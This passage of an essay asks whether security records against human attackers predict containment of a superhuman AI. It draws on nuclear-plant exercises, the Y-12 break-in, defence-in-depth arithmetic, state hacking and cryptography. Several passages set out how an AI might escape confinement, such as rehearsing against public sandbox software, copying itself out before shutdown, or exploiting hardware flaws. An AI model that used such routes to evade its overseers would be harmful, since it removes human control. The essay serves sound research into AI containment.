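GAO also found that preparation made a large difference. Plants had up to a year's notice, and 45 of the 80 evaluations took place after a plant had added guards, barriers or training. Attackers won at least once in 22% of those, compared with 54% of the 35 evaluations with no reported additions. The 54% figure probably understates how often attackers would beat ordinary security. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the security plan required, usually without this being recorded in the report.

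The attackers in those years were not very good either. They were off-duty guards and managers with no training in offensive tactics, and they generally carried rubber guns. No exercise used all the capabilities in the design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that testing them all would have produced so many defeats that the NRC might have ended the programme.

This history is fairly good evidence that the chance of a breach depends on the capability gap between attackers and defenders. The organisers knew that stronger attackers would win more often and set the attackers' strength accordingly. The improvement since then is more impressive because today's attackers are better trained and represent a greater threat. Better security is probably the main reason for it, although plants have also had twenty years to learn how the tests work.

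The record of mock attacks may soon end. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed letting plants write their own scenarios and dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which the NRC's staff think encourage a win-or-lose attitude. King also announced a limit on how many of the threat's capabilities one exercise may combine, and an end to live tests of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the commissioners' approval of the new approach to outcomes and scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, each plant will run its own exercise and the NRC will only observe. Edwin Lyman, who directs the Union of Concerned Scientists' work on nuclear safety, compared such exercises to professional wrestling in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC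 Loses Independence* (2026).

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, holds the main American stock of highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Department of Energy, which owns the complex, ran harder mock attacks than the NRC did. GAO reported in 2003 that the department trained its mock attackers to think like terrorists, tested the full design basis threat and often went beyond it.

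Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the site's fences with bolt cutters. They were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun; Michael Walli, 63; and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. They had no guns and no help from inside. They reached the outer wall of the building where the uranium is stored, hung banners, painted slogans, splashed human blood and chipped the concrete with a hammer.

An intruder at Y-12 was supposed to face fences, motion sensors, cameras, patrols and armed guards inside the building. The sensors raised an alarm, but they had produced so many false ones that the guards had stopped taking them seriously, and a camera that would have let the guards check this one had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists was slow to treat them as intruders.

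This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several barriers at once. The cameras, the patrols and the guards indoors all depended on somebody believing an alarm, and the staff had learned not to after months of false alarms and broken equipment. The fences could only delay an intruder, which helps only if guards respond. The activists never tried to enter the building, so their success is not evidence that its thick walls would have failed.

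They were also far weaker than the attackers the site was supposed to defeat. A site that can stop trained commandos should be able to stop three people with bolt cutters if its defences are the same in both cases. Here they differed, because guards in an exercise know that an attack is coming, unlike guards on an ordinary Saturday morning. Guards at Y-12 had sometimes known even more. In a 2003 test they won all four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted at least two defeats, and the department's inspector general found that two of the guards had seen the simulations beforehand.

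A plant that passes its exercises has shown that, when prepared, it can usually beat attackers of the specified kind. Its owners claim nothing about stronger attackers. The NRC expects guards who face a larger force to keep fighting, with a "graded reduction in effectiveness", but its inspections do not measure how steep that reduction would be. People who have worked on this problem for fifty years therefore do not extrapolate their record even to a larger group of human attackers. Anyone who cites that record as evidence about a superhuman opponent claims more for it than the regulator does.

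### The arithmetic of layers

One reply to the argument from unequal opponents is defence in depth, in which an attacker has to get through several barriers in sequence, so no single barrier has to hold. Suppose an attacker beats each of five barriers one time in ten. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of a breach is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That figure depends entirely on the assumption of independence, and nobody could confirm it directly, since by the rule for records without breaches that would take about 300,000 failed attempts.

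Y-12 is an example of how that assumption can fail. Engineers often allow for shared faults with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming devised in the 1970s for reactor safety equipment. The model assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures has a common cause that defeats all the barriers together, and that the other failures are independent. If there are n barriers and each fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is

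P ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With five barriers, p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.000006. The chance of a breach is about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher than if the barriers failed independently. The first term does not depend on the number of barriers, so adding more of the same kind would hardly help.

For hardware, engineers typically use a β of between 1% and 10%, based on past faults. Those faults are accidental, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for shared weaknesses. If every alarm runs on the same power supply, an intelligent intruder will target it. β is therefore probably higher for a very capable attacker than estimates from accidents or ordinary attackers would suggest. Removing common causes of failure is clearly worthwhile, and OpenAI called for independent controls after an incident with its AI agents in July 2026.

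Even if barriers fail independently, a more skilled attacker can beat each one more often. If such an attacker beats each of five barriers half the time, all five fail together about 3% of the time, more than 3,000 times the original figure.

| Number of barriers | Ordinary attacker (10% each) | Better attacker (50% each) | Ratio | Ordinary attacker, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 10% |
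| 2 | 1% | 25% | 25 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 125 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.1% | 3,125 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | about 10 million | 1.0% |

The better attacker is five times as likely to beat any one barrier. Because the chances of beating each barrier multiply, that attacker is 5⁵, or 3,125, times as likely to beat all five. In the earlier toy model, five barriers that each have the gentle slope of 0.5 combine into a system with a slope of about 2.5 while breaches are rare, which is steeper than the model's steep line.

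Layers protect against the better attacker, whose chance of getting through falls from 50% with one barrier to 3% with five. But the more independent layers a system has, the less we can learn from its record against ordinary attackers about how it would fare against better ones. Cutting the better attacker's chance to 1 in 100,000 would take 17 barriers. An attacker who beat each barrier nine times in ten would have a 59% chance of getting through five, and cutting that chance to 1 in 100,000 would take 110.

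Common causes of failure weaken this effect, because barriers that fail together behave more like a single barrier. With β = 0.1, the better attacker gets through five barriers about 7% of the time, only seven times as often as the ordinary attacker.

Attacker skill can also be a common cause of failure. Suppose nine attackers in ten are ordinary and the tenth is the better one. A tester who measured each barrier separately would find that attackers beat it 14% of the time on average, and multiplying those rates would give an overall breach rate of about 1 in 19,000. The true rate is about 1 in 320, and the better attacker is responsible for nearly all of it. The barriers share no faults, but they tend to fail together because the same person is good at beating all of them.

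### The best case for layers

Defenders of the reply can object that real barriers require different skills to defeat. A good lock-picker may be bad at bribing guards, and neither skill helps much with two metres of concrete. If a better planner gains an advantage at only three of the five barriers, and the other two still fail one time in ten, the chance of a breach is 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 32. This is a strong argument for building barriers of different kinds, but it partly depends on the attacker being human. People specialise, and a small team can bring only a few specialities, whereas one AI system might be good at finding software flaws, forging documents and persuading people. The system would still need hands or machines to get through concrete, so concrete would remain a different kind of barrier.

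Detection may matter even more. The five-barrier calculation assumes the attacker gets one try at each. With 22 unnoticed tries at each barrier and a 10% chance of success per try, the attacker would have about a 60% chance of getting through all five. An alarm that brings guards prevents these repeated tries. The barriers then only have to delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive, and even a very clever intruder needs time to cut through a wall.

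Much of this advantage comes from the intruder having a body. Someone crossing open ground needs minutes, and the guards can arrest or shoot them. An AI working through software might finish before a person had read the alert, so the response would have to be automatic. Switching off the computer would stop the AI more completely than an arrest stops a person, provided the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere. In both cases, a person or an automatic system has to act on the alarm, and security staff at Y-12 did not take theirs seriously.

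The last advantage is that most attackers cannot rehearse. The NRC's mock attackers get two weeks to practise a plan based on the inspectors' tour of the site, but real intruders usually meet each barrier for the first time during the attack. A failed practice run at the real fence could put them in prison. An attacker who faces five unfamiliar barriers in a row is likely to make a mistake at one of them.

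For an AI, this depends mainly on what it knows about its surroundings. Attackers can't copy a nuclear plant's fence to practise on, but much of the software used to confine AI systems is public, and a system with enough computing power and privacy could attack its own copy repeatedly. However capable the system was, it could not practise against a barrier it knew nothing about. Defenders can also rehearse, and an AI developer can use its own models to stage the mock attacks.

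## State hackers against weaker defenders

Intelligence services often break into the computers of companies, small agencies and private individuals, who have far less money and staff for security. The individual hackers and defenders come from the same range of human ability, but the two sides still differ substantially in capability. These contests therefore challenge the argument's second step, which treats opponents as roughly matched because they are human.

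### RAND's scale of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, covers how AI developers could stop others from stealing their models. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorts attackers into five levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the theft of research ideas.

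| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Independent layers of defence recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Days | $1,000 | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hacker working alone | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | 4 |
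| 5 | Strongest states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 8 |

The largest budget is a million times the smallest. Attackers at level 5 also have expertise "years ahead" of anything public, and infrastructure their governments have built over decades.

Each attacker level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the matching attacker. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that a developer at that level could credibly claim to stop most of the strongest states' top-priority operations. Like the design basis threat for a nuclear plant, each level gives no assurance against attackers above it.

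RAND's recommended number of layers doubles at each of the top two levels. Suppose a criminal group beats each layer 10% of the time, and so gets through two independent layers 1% of the time. Four layers would limit an attacker who beats each one 32% of the time to the same 1% success rate, and eight would do the same for an attacker who beats each one 56% of the time. RAND based its numbers on expert judgement, not this calculation, but they suggest that the experts expected each layer to fail more often against states.

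The experts also rated how feasible 38 types of attack were at each level. Eight were probably out of reach for attackers at the first three levels but feasible for states. A company that had fought off criminals for years would have no record against those eight.

Experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 defences were enough to stop anybody, while others claimed that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. Their disagreement suggests that even experts have a poor idea of how steeply the breach rate rises with the capability of human attackers.

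In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A 2025 report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, reached a similar conclusion about existing data centres and AI labs.

The outlook has improved since then. In March 2026 an industry task force published a draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to put SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, developers could already use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running trained models if they accepted limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter. The 2024 report had assumed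 that a commercial model must be constantly available online, so much of the progress seems to come from dropping that requirement. Private firms may also be unable to reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that only governments have some of the necessary powers and facilities.

No state is publicly known to have attacked an SL5 data centre, so there is no record of how often such a centre is breached, even by human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against an AI model that tries to copy itself out, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically to stop such a model.

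### What testers found

Most defenders are nowhere near SL5. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that nearly all the American weapons that Defense Department testers examined in development between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could jeopardise the mission. Two testers got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. On one system, the developers had fixed only one of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found.

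The testers used tools and techniques from only the lower three of the department's four tiers of attacker, so they were not imitating a strong opponent. Even so, one team went unnoticed for several weeks, and another went unnoticed while being deliberately noisy. Operators of one system ignored a working intrusion alarm because it was always red, much as the guards at Y-12 had stopped trusting their sensors. When a team restarted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal.

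The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, runs similar tests on organisations that agree to them. CISA (2023) described a test in which the staff of an organisation with mature security never noticed the testers, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. In 2023 CISA imitated a state attacker against a large federal agency without warning its network defenders. The testers took over the agency's main network and moved from there into another organisation. Nobody detected them during this phase, which lasted about five months.

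CISA tested the defences of two organisations at the same time and published the results in August 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the testers used nearly identical methods against a government services organisation and a water utility. The government services organisation never noticed the intrusion, while the utility took 2, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate the first three computers the testers broke into.

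With the attackers held constant, the difference must come mainly from the defenders. WaterISAC attributes it to the utility's staff, who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, rather than to money. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the other organisation's security team was receiving thousands of false alarms. The team looked at some of the real alerts and dismissed them as false too, which the testers confirmed by reading its email.

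The testers eventually took full control of both networks. However, eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the utility stopped the initial intrusion, and the testers then continued as if it had succeeded. The utility's later loss of control is therefore evidence of what could happen after a break-in, but not of how likely a break-in is.

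Staff at three of the four organisations in these CISA tests never noticed the attack. That is not a reliable rate, because CISA publishes only some of its tests and may choose the most instructive ones.

It is also hard to tell from such tests how steeply breaches increase with the capability gap. If attackers of modest ability can already get into nearly every system, stronger attackers have little room to do better. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, because success depended mostly on defenders' mistakes, such as leaving passwords exposed. The tests do give a lower bound on the breach rate for more capable opponents, which is close to 100% for weapons like those in GAO's review.

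### How long intruders stay hidden

Real intruders now have less time before they are detected than they did a decade ago. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of the security company's investigations, reports a median of 14 days between break-in and detection in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, a site that reposts security news. The site also reports that victims discovered 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves and outsiders discovered 34%.

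Spies stay hidden for much longer. Endigest, which summarises company blogs, gives a figure of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant's (2026) executive edition attributes the recent rise in the overall median largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on unmonitored devices. Skill is only part of the explanation, because spies don't have to announce themselves as criminals seeking a ransom do. These figures also exclude undetected intrusions.

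Two state operations lasted even longer. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. By one estimate, the plant replaced about a thousand centrifuges, apparently without its staff knowing why they were failing. In June 2010, a small antivirus company in Belarus found the program while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. That version had been spreading for a year. Someone had submitted an earlier version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but researchers did not recognise it until 2013.

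By September 2019, hackers had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software helps thousands of organisations manage their networks. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. From March 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed updates that the hackers had altered, and the hackers then broke into about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, fifteen months after it began. Its staff had noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to log in as one of their colleagues.

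Defenders missed an earlier chance to catch them. In May 2020, the Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from one of its servers and called in outside investigators. SolarWinds' engineers also looked for a flaw in their software, but nobody found the cause.

A restarting computer and an unfamiliar phone are small slips that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Other attackers apparently avoid such slips, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public.

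### Where the weaker side held

Weaker defenders sometimes keep strong attackers out. In the first of the CISA tests, two-factor authentication kept the testers out of one sensitive system, and they ran out of time before they could break into another. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote attackers, but not people with physical access.

The best-known success is Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that Apple introduced in 2022 for people whom governments might target with commercial spyware. NSO Group, an Israeli company, was then the largest supplier of such spyware. Fortune (2022) reported that news organisations had linked its technology to attempted and successful hacks of 37 journalists' phones.

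Lockdown Mode protects a phone by blocking most message attachments, link previews, video calls from strangers and some of the technology that makes web pages run quickly. If the phone never runs the code that opens a certain kind of attachment, nobody can exploit a flaw in that code, even if Apple does not know the flaw exists. This reduces the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can try to get in. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a particular bug is "just a detail".

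Apple said it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. The head of Amnesty International's security lab had seen no evidence of one either. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, has documented the mode blocking attempts with NSO's Pegasus and a rival product, Predator, according to Particle.news' *Apple Says No Devices in Lockdown Mode Have Been Hacked*. As of December 2026, no public case appears to contradict Apple's statement.

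There are few documented attempts, though, so the true success rate could still be fairly high. A successful attack might also leave no trace. Google's researchers found that some spyware stops when it detects Lockdown Mode, as Particle.news also reports. Its makers may be saving an expensive tool for easier targets. If so, the record partly reflects their choices rather than the strength of Lockdown Mode.

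It is also debatable whether the side that won here was the weaker one. A journalist has far fewer resources than a government that buys spyware, but Apple, which designed the phone, is one of the richest companies in the world. If Apple counts as part of the defence, the defenders may well have been stronger than the attacker.

### A gap in resources or in understanding

Someone who accepts the original argument can reply that states are ahead of their victims only in money, people and time, and that the victims' own experts could have thought of the same attacks. When the stronger side is ahead in understanding, the weaker side cannot conceive of the winning move, as in Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner.

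Events after the discoveries support this reply. Outside analysts took about five months to establish that Stuxnet targeted the kind of equipment that drives centrifuges. FireEye published a technical description of the SolarWinds attack within days of tracing it. The federal agency that CISA tested in 2023 could also work out the full extent of the damage, but only by analysing all its records.

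But the most capable states are ahead in knowledge as well as money. RAND collected many examples of states that used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. In an older case, from 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device hidden inside. The device had no battery or wires and worked only when someone outside aimed a radio signal at it. The seal hung in the ambassador's residence for seven years before the Americans found the device, and Western specialists then needed weeks to work out how it operated. Their governments were not short of money or staff, so the gap was in understanding, though it was temporary.

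Every known gap of this kind has closed, because people on the weaker side could learn what the other side knew. But investigators can only study attacks they have recognised, so it is not very informative that they understood all the attacks they know about. The early version of Stuxnet sat unrecognised in a collection of suspicious programs for more than five years, and the weapon operators in GAO's review mistook a simulated attack for an ordinary crash. An attack that nobody could understand would probably be recorded as an equipment fault, if at all.

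Understanding an attack afterwards helps defenders stop the next one, as it did for the guards at Colditz, but that is too late if the first breach does irreversible harm. Greater resources have been enough to defeat most of the defences described here, so an AI could defeat them too without using any idea beyond human comprehension. Many fast copies of a model would be equivalent to a large staff, and AI is already making software flaws easier to find.

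The second step of the argument is therefore wrong as stated, since having humans on both sides does not make them roughly matched. The narrower claim that defenders in every known case could have understood the attack with enough time and help still holds. That is enough reason not to infer directly from Lockdown Mode's clean record that it would stop a superhuman attacker, who might find a way through the code the phone still runs. But no attacker can exploit code that never runs, so the protection that comes from disabling code does not depend on the two sides being matched.

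## Ciphers and the appeal to physical limits

Code that never runs is a barrier that works equally well against every opponent. People who are optimistic about containment often generalise from such examples. They argue that if a barrier rests on mathematics or physics, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference, so what held against humans will hold against anything. Ciphers are a good test of this argument because their designers can state exactly what an attacker would have to do. AI models have also begun to attack ciphers, so there is some direct evidence about non-human opponents.

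### The one-time pad

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that one cipher, the one-time pad, is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The sender numbers the letters from 0 (A) to 25 (Z) and adds a secret random key to the message, letter by letter, going back to 0 after 25. The receiver, who has the same key, subtracts it. With the key XMCKLQ, the message ATTACK becomes XFVKNA.

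An eavesdropper who intercepts XFVKNA can try other keys, but some of them also produce sensible messages.

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| XMCKLQ | ATTACK |
| UBQGAX | DEFEND |
| GBCCWW | RETIRE |

There are 26⁶ possible keys, or about 309 million. Trying them all produces every six-letter string exactly once, with no sign of which is right. More formally, exactly one key turns any given message M into the ciphertext C, so P(C | M) is 1/26⁶ for every M. P(C) is therefore also 1/26⁶, and by Bayes' rule

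P(M | C) = P(M) × P(C | M) / P(C) = P(M)

An eavesdropper, however intelligent, can learn only the message's length from the ciphertext, because the ciphertext contains no other information about the message.

The proof assumes that the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Shannon also showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so no design can avoid having to make and deliver that much key.

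The Soviet Union used one-time pads for its diplomatic and spy messages. In early 1942, under wartime pressure, the pads' makers printed tens of thousands of pages twice. If two messages share a key, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. An analyst who correctly guesses that one message contains ATTACK can then read DEFEND in the other, and finding a sensible word there confirms the guess.

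American codebreakers began work on this traffic in 1943, in a project later named Venona, and discovered the duplicates that year. By the time the project ended in 1980, they had read about 3,000 messages, in whole or in part, out of hundreds of thousands. One of the spies they identified was Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the atomic bomb. They could not read messages encrypted with pages the Soviets had used only once. Shannon's theorem held throughout, and the codebreakers succeeded because the people making the pads had broken one of its conditions by duplicating pages.

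### The energy needed to try every key

Most ciphers use a short key over and over, so in principle an attacker can try every key until one produces a readable message. Physics sets a minimum on the energy this search takes. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The table is based on the assumption that trying each key erases only one bit, though a real test would need to erase far more.

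| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0002 joules | Lifting a paper clip by 2 cm |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁸ joules | 14 hours of the world's energy use |
| 256 bits | 10⁷⁷ | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | 3 × 10²² years of the Sun's output |

Physics alone therefore rules out a search for a 256-bit key on any ordinary computer, but not a search for a 128-bit key, which would need less than 0.2% of a year's world energy use. Current engineering limits protect the 128-bit key. Efficient Bitcoin-mining machines, which do a comparable calculation, use about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per attempt, or five billion times Landauer's minimum. At that rate, trying 2¹²⁸ keys would use as much energy as the world does in about 8 million years. A more capable adversary might build better machines, so this protection depends on the adversary's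 capability.

Even for 256-bit keys, the energy argument has an exception. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing anything. The argument does not apply to such a computer, though nobody has built a useful one.

A quantum computer could search for a key faster with Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among N in about √N steps. A 256-bit key would then take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, and a 128-bit key about 2⁶⁴ instead of 2¹²⁸. At a billion steps a second, that is still about 10²² years for the 256-bit key and roughly 500 years for the 128-bit key. Because the steps have to run in sequence, using 10,000 such computers would make the search only about 100 times faster, so the 128-bit key would take about five years. Researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm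 can do much better if the attacker knows nothing about the cipher's internal structure.

### Enigma

That last condition is the weak point of every argument based on the number of keys. A cipher that consistently replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, billions of times more than a 56-bit cipher has, but newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles by counting common letters.

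Enigma, the cipher machine of the German armed forces in the Second World War, failed in a similar way. The army's version had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many for anyone to try. The rotors contributed a factor of only about a million, and the plugboard, whose ten cables swapped pairs of letters, contributed a factor of about 150 trillion.

Polish mathematicians worked out the rotor wiring in 1932, helped by documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. In Britain, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a machine called the bombe, which started from a guess at part of a message, such as a routine phrase in a weather report. For each rotor setting, the bombe assumed one plugboard swap and followed its consequences through the guessed text until they led to a contradiction. These contradictions ruled out most rotor settings without a search through the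 plugboard's trillions of arrangements, so the codebreakers had only about a million possibilities to test. Enigma also never turned a letter into itself, so they could reject a 20-letter guess at more than half of the wrong positions in a message.

The German navy investigated suspicious losses several times and concluded that its cipher was secure. Its experts had counted the keys correctly, but the count mattered only against an attacker who tried them one by one. The two sides were evenly matched, so even a small advantage in method can make an enormous margin of security useless.

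### Hardness that nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that the ciphers protecting the internet are hard to break. RSA, one of the most widely used, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. A large quantum computer could find them quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. No fast method for ordinary computers is publicly known, but there may be one.

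Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, while SciTechDaily gives 2,048 bits as the minimum for current practice. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. According to *New RSA number factored*, a number of that size offers about as much security as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but later accounts credit Cognition's coding agent, Devin. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of the AI developer Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude sixteen days after Lu's record.

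These records came from better engineering. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The best known factoring method takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. By this formula a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard. The same software would therefore need about 900 GPU-years for 1,024 bits, which a large company could afford, and about a trillion for 2,048 bits.

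A better method would change those numbers, and AI models have started to find better methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks found by a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to a LessWrong summary, *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026), one attack means that HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, would need keys twice as long for the same security. The model found it in about 60 hours for about $100,000, and the person running the experiment had little relevant expertise. The other attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, that was weakened by using only seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. Neither attack affects any system in use. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper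 to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them.

Other results have undermined assumptions without threatening any real key. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, more than any computer could store. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, one of the two mathematicians who had proposed the hypothesis found the first version of the proof unreadable, and a team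 of experts wrote a clearer one.

The US standards agency NIST has chosen schemes meant to resist quantum computers as replacements for RSA and similar systems. Several rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic reported a quantum attack on lattices with a certain structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack outperforms older ones only at enormous sizes and would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of NIST's standards. Other results in the same collection strengthened the theoretical case for lattices without that structure, so AI research can also help the defence. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, which is a form of defence in depth.

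A more serious announcement followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography used online. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the systems they affect. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other government offices judged that the findings pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not say which systems are affected. NIST (2026) remains confident in its new standards. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considered 2,048-bit RSA keys out of reach of ordinary computers, and Kovacs reported in November that they were still secure, but both articles appeared before the December announcement.

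This is the closest so far to a direct test of whether a security record against humans carries over to AI, and for some ciphers it did not. Human cryptographers had studied the internet's main ciphers for years without publishing these weaknesses, and the models found them within months. It is still unclear how serious the failure is, because the companies have not disclosed what resources an attack would require. Part of the record has held so far, since no one has publicly reported a practical attack on the full AES cipher.

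### Software with a proof

Mathematicians can prove that some programs are correct, but no one has proved that RSA is secure. The best-known example of a proven program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. It could therefore be used to confine programs in a test environment. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. Later work extended it to the compiled code on some processors and showed that, in a suitable configuration, a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission.

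The guarantee covers every program that could run on the kernel, whoever or whatever wrote it. Professional hackers also tested seL4 in a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. They started with control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not break out of it. By the rule for records without breaches, a few failed attempts are almost no evidence of security, so most of the confidence in seL4 has to come from the proof.

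The proof assumes that the hardware works as described, that certain start-up and low-level code is correct, and that devices do not bypass the kernel to write to memory. It does not exclude timing channels, in which the time operations take reveals information about one program to another.

Researchers have since found attacks that exploit these gaps. In 2014 a group showed that repeatedly reading the same row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2018 others published Spectre and Meltdown, which let a program infer secret data from side effects of the way processors guess what to do next. Processors had been guessing this way for about twenty years. A superhuman attacker would presumably look for more flaws of this kind, since it could not get in through the code itself. Defenders can respond by proving more of the system correct, which should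 become easier now that AI models can write machine-checked proofs.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued the opposite, that total containment is impossible in principle. Their argument builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

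1. Suppose a checker could always determine whether running a program R on an input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input.
5. Turing proved this impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

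The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to the programs on a laptop if one ignores the laptop's limited memory. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people use smartphones every day without a formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war.

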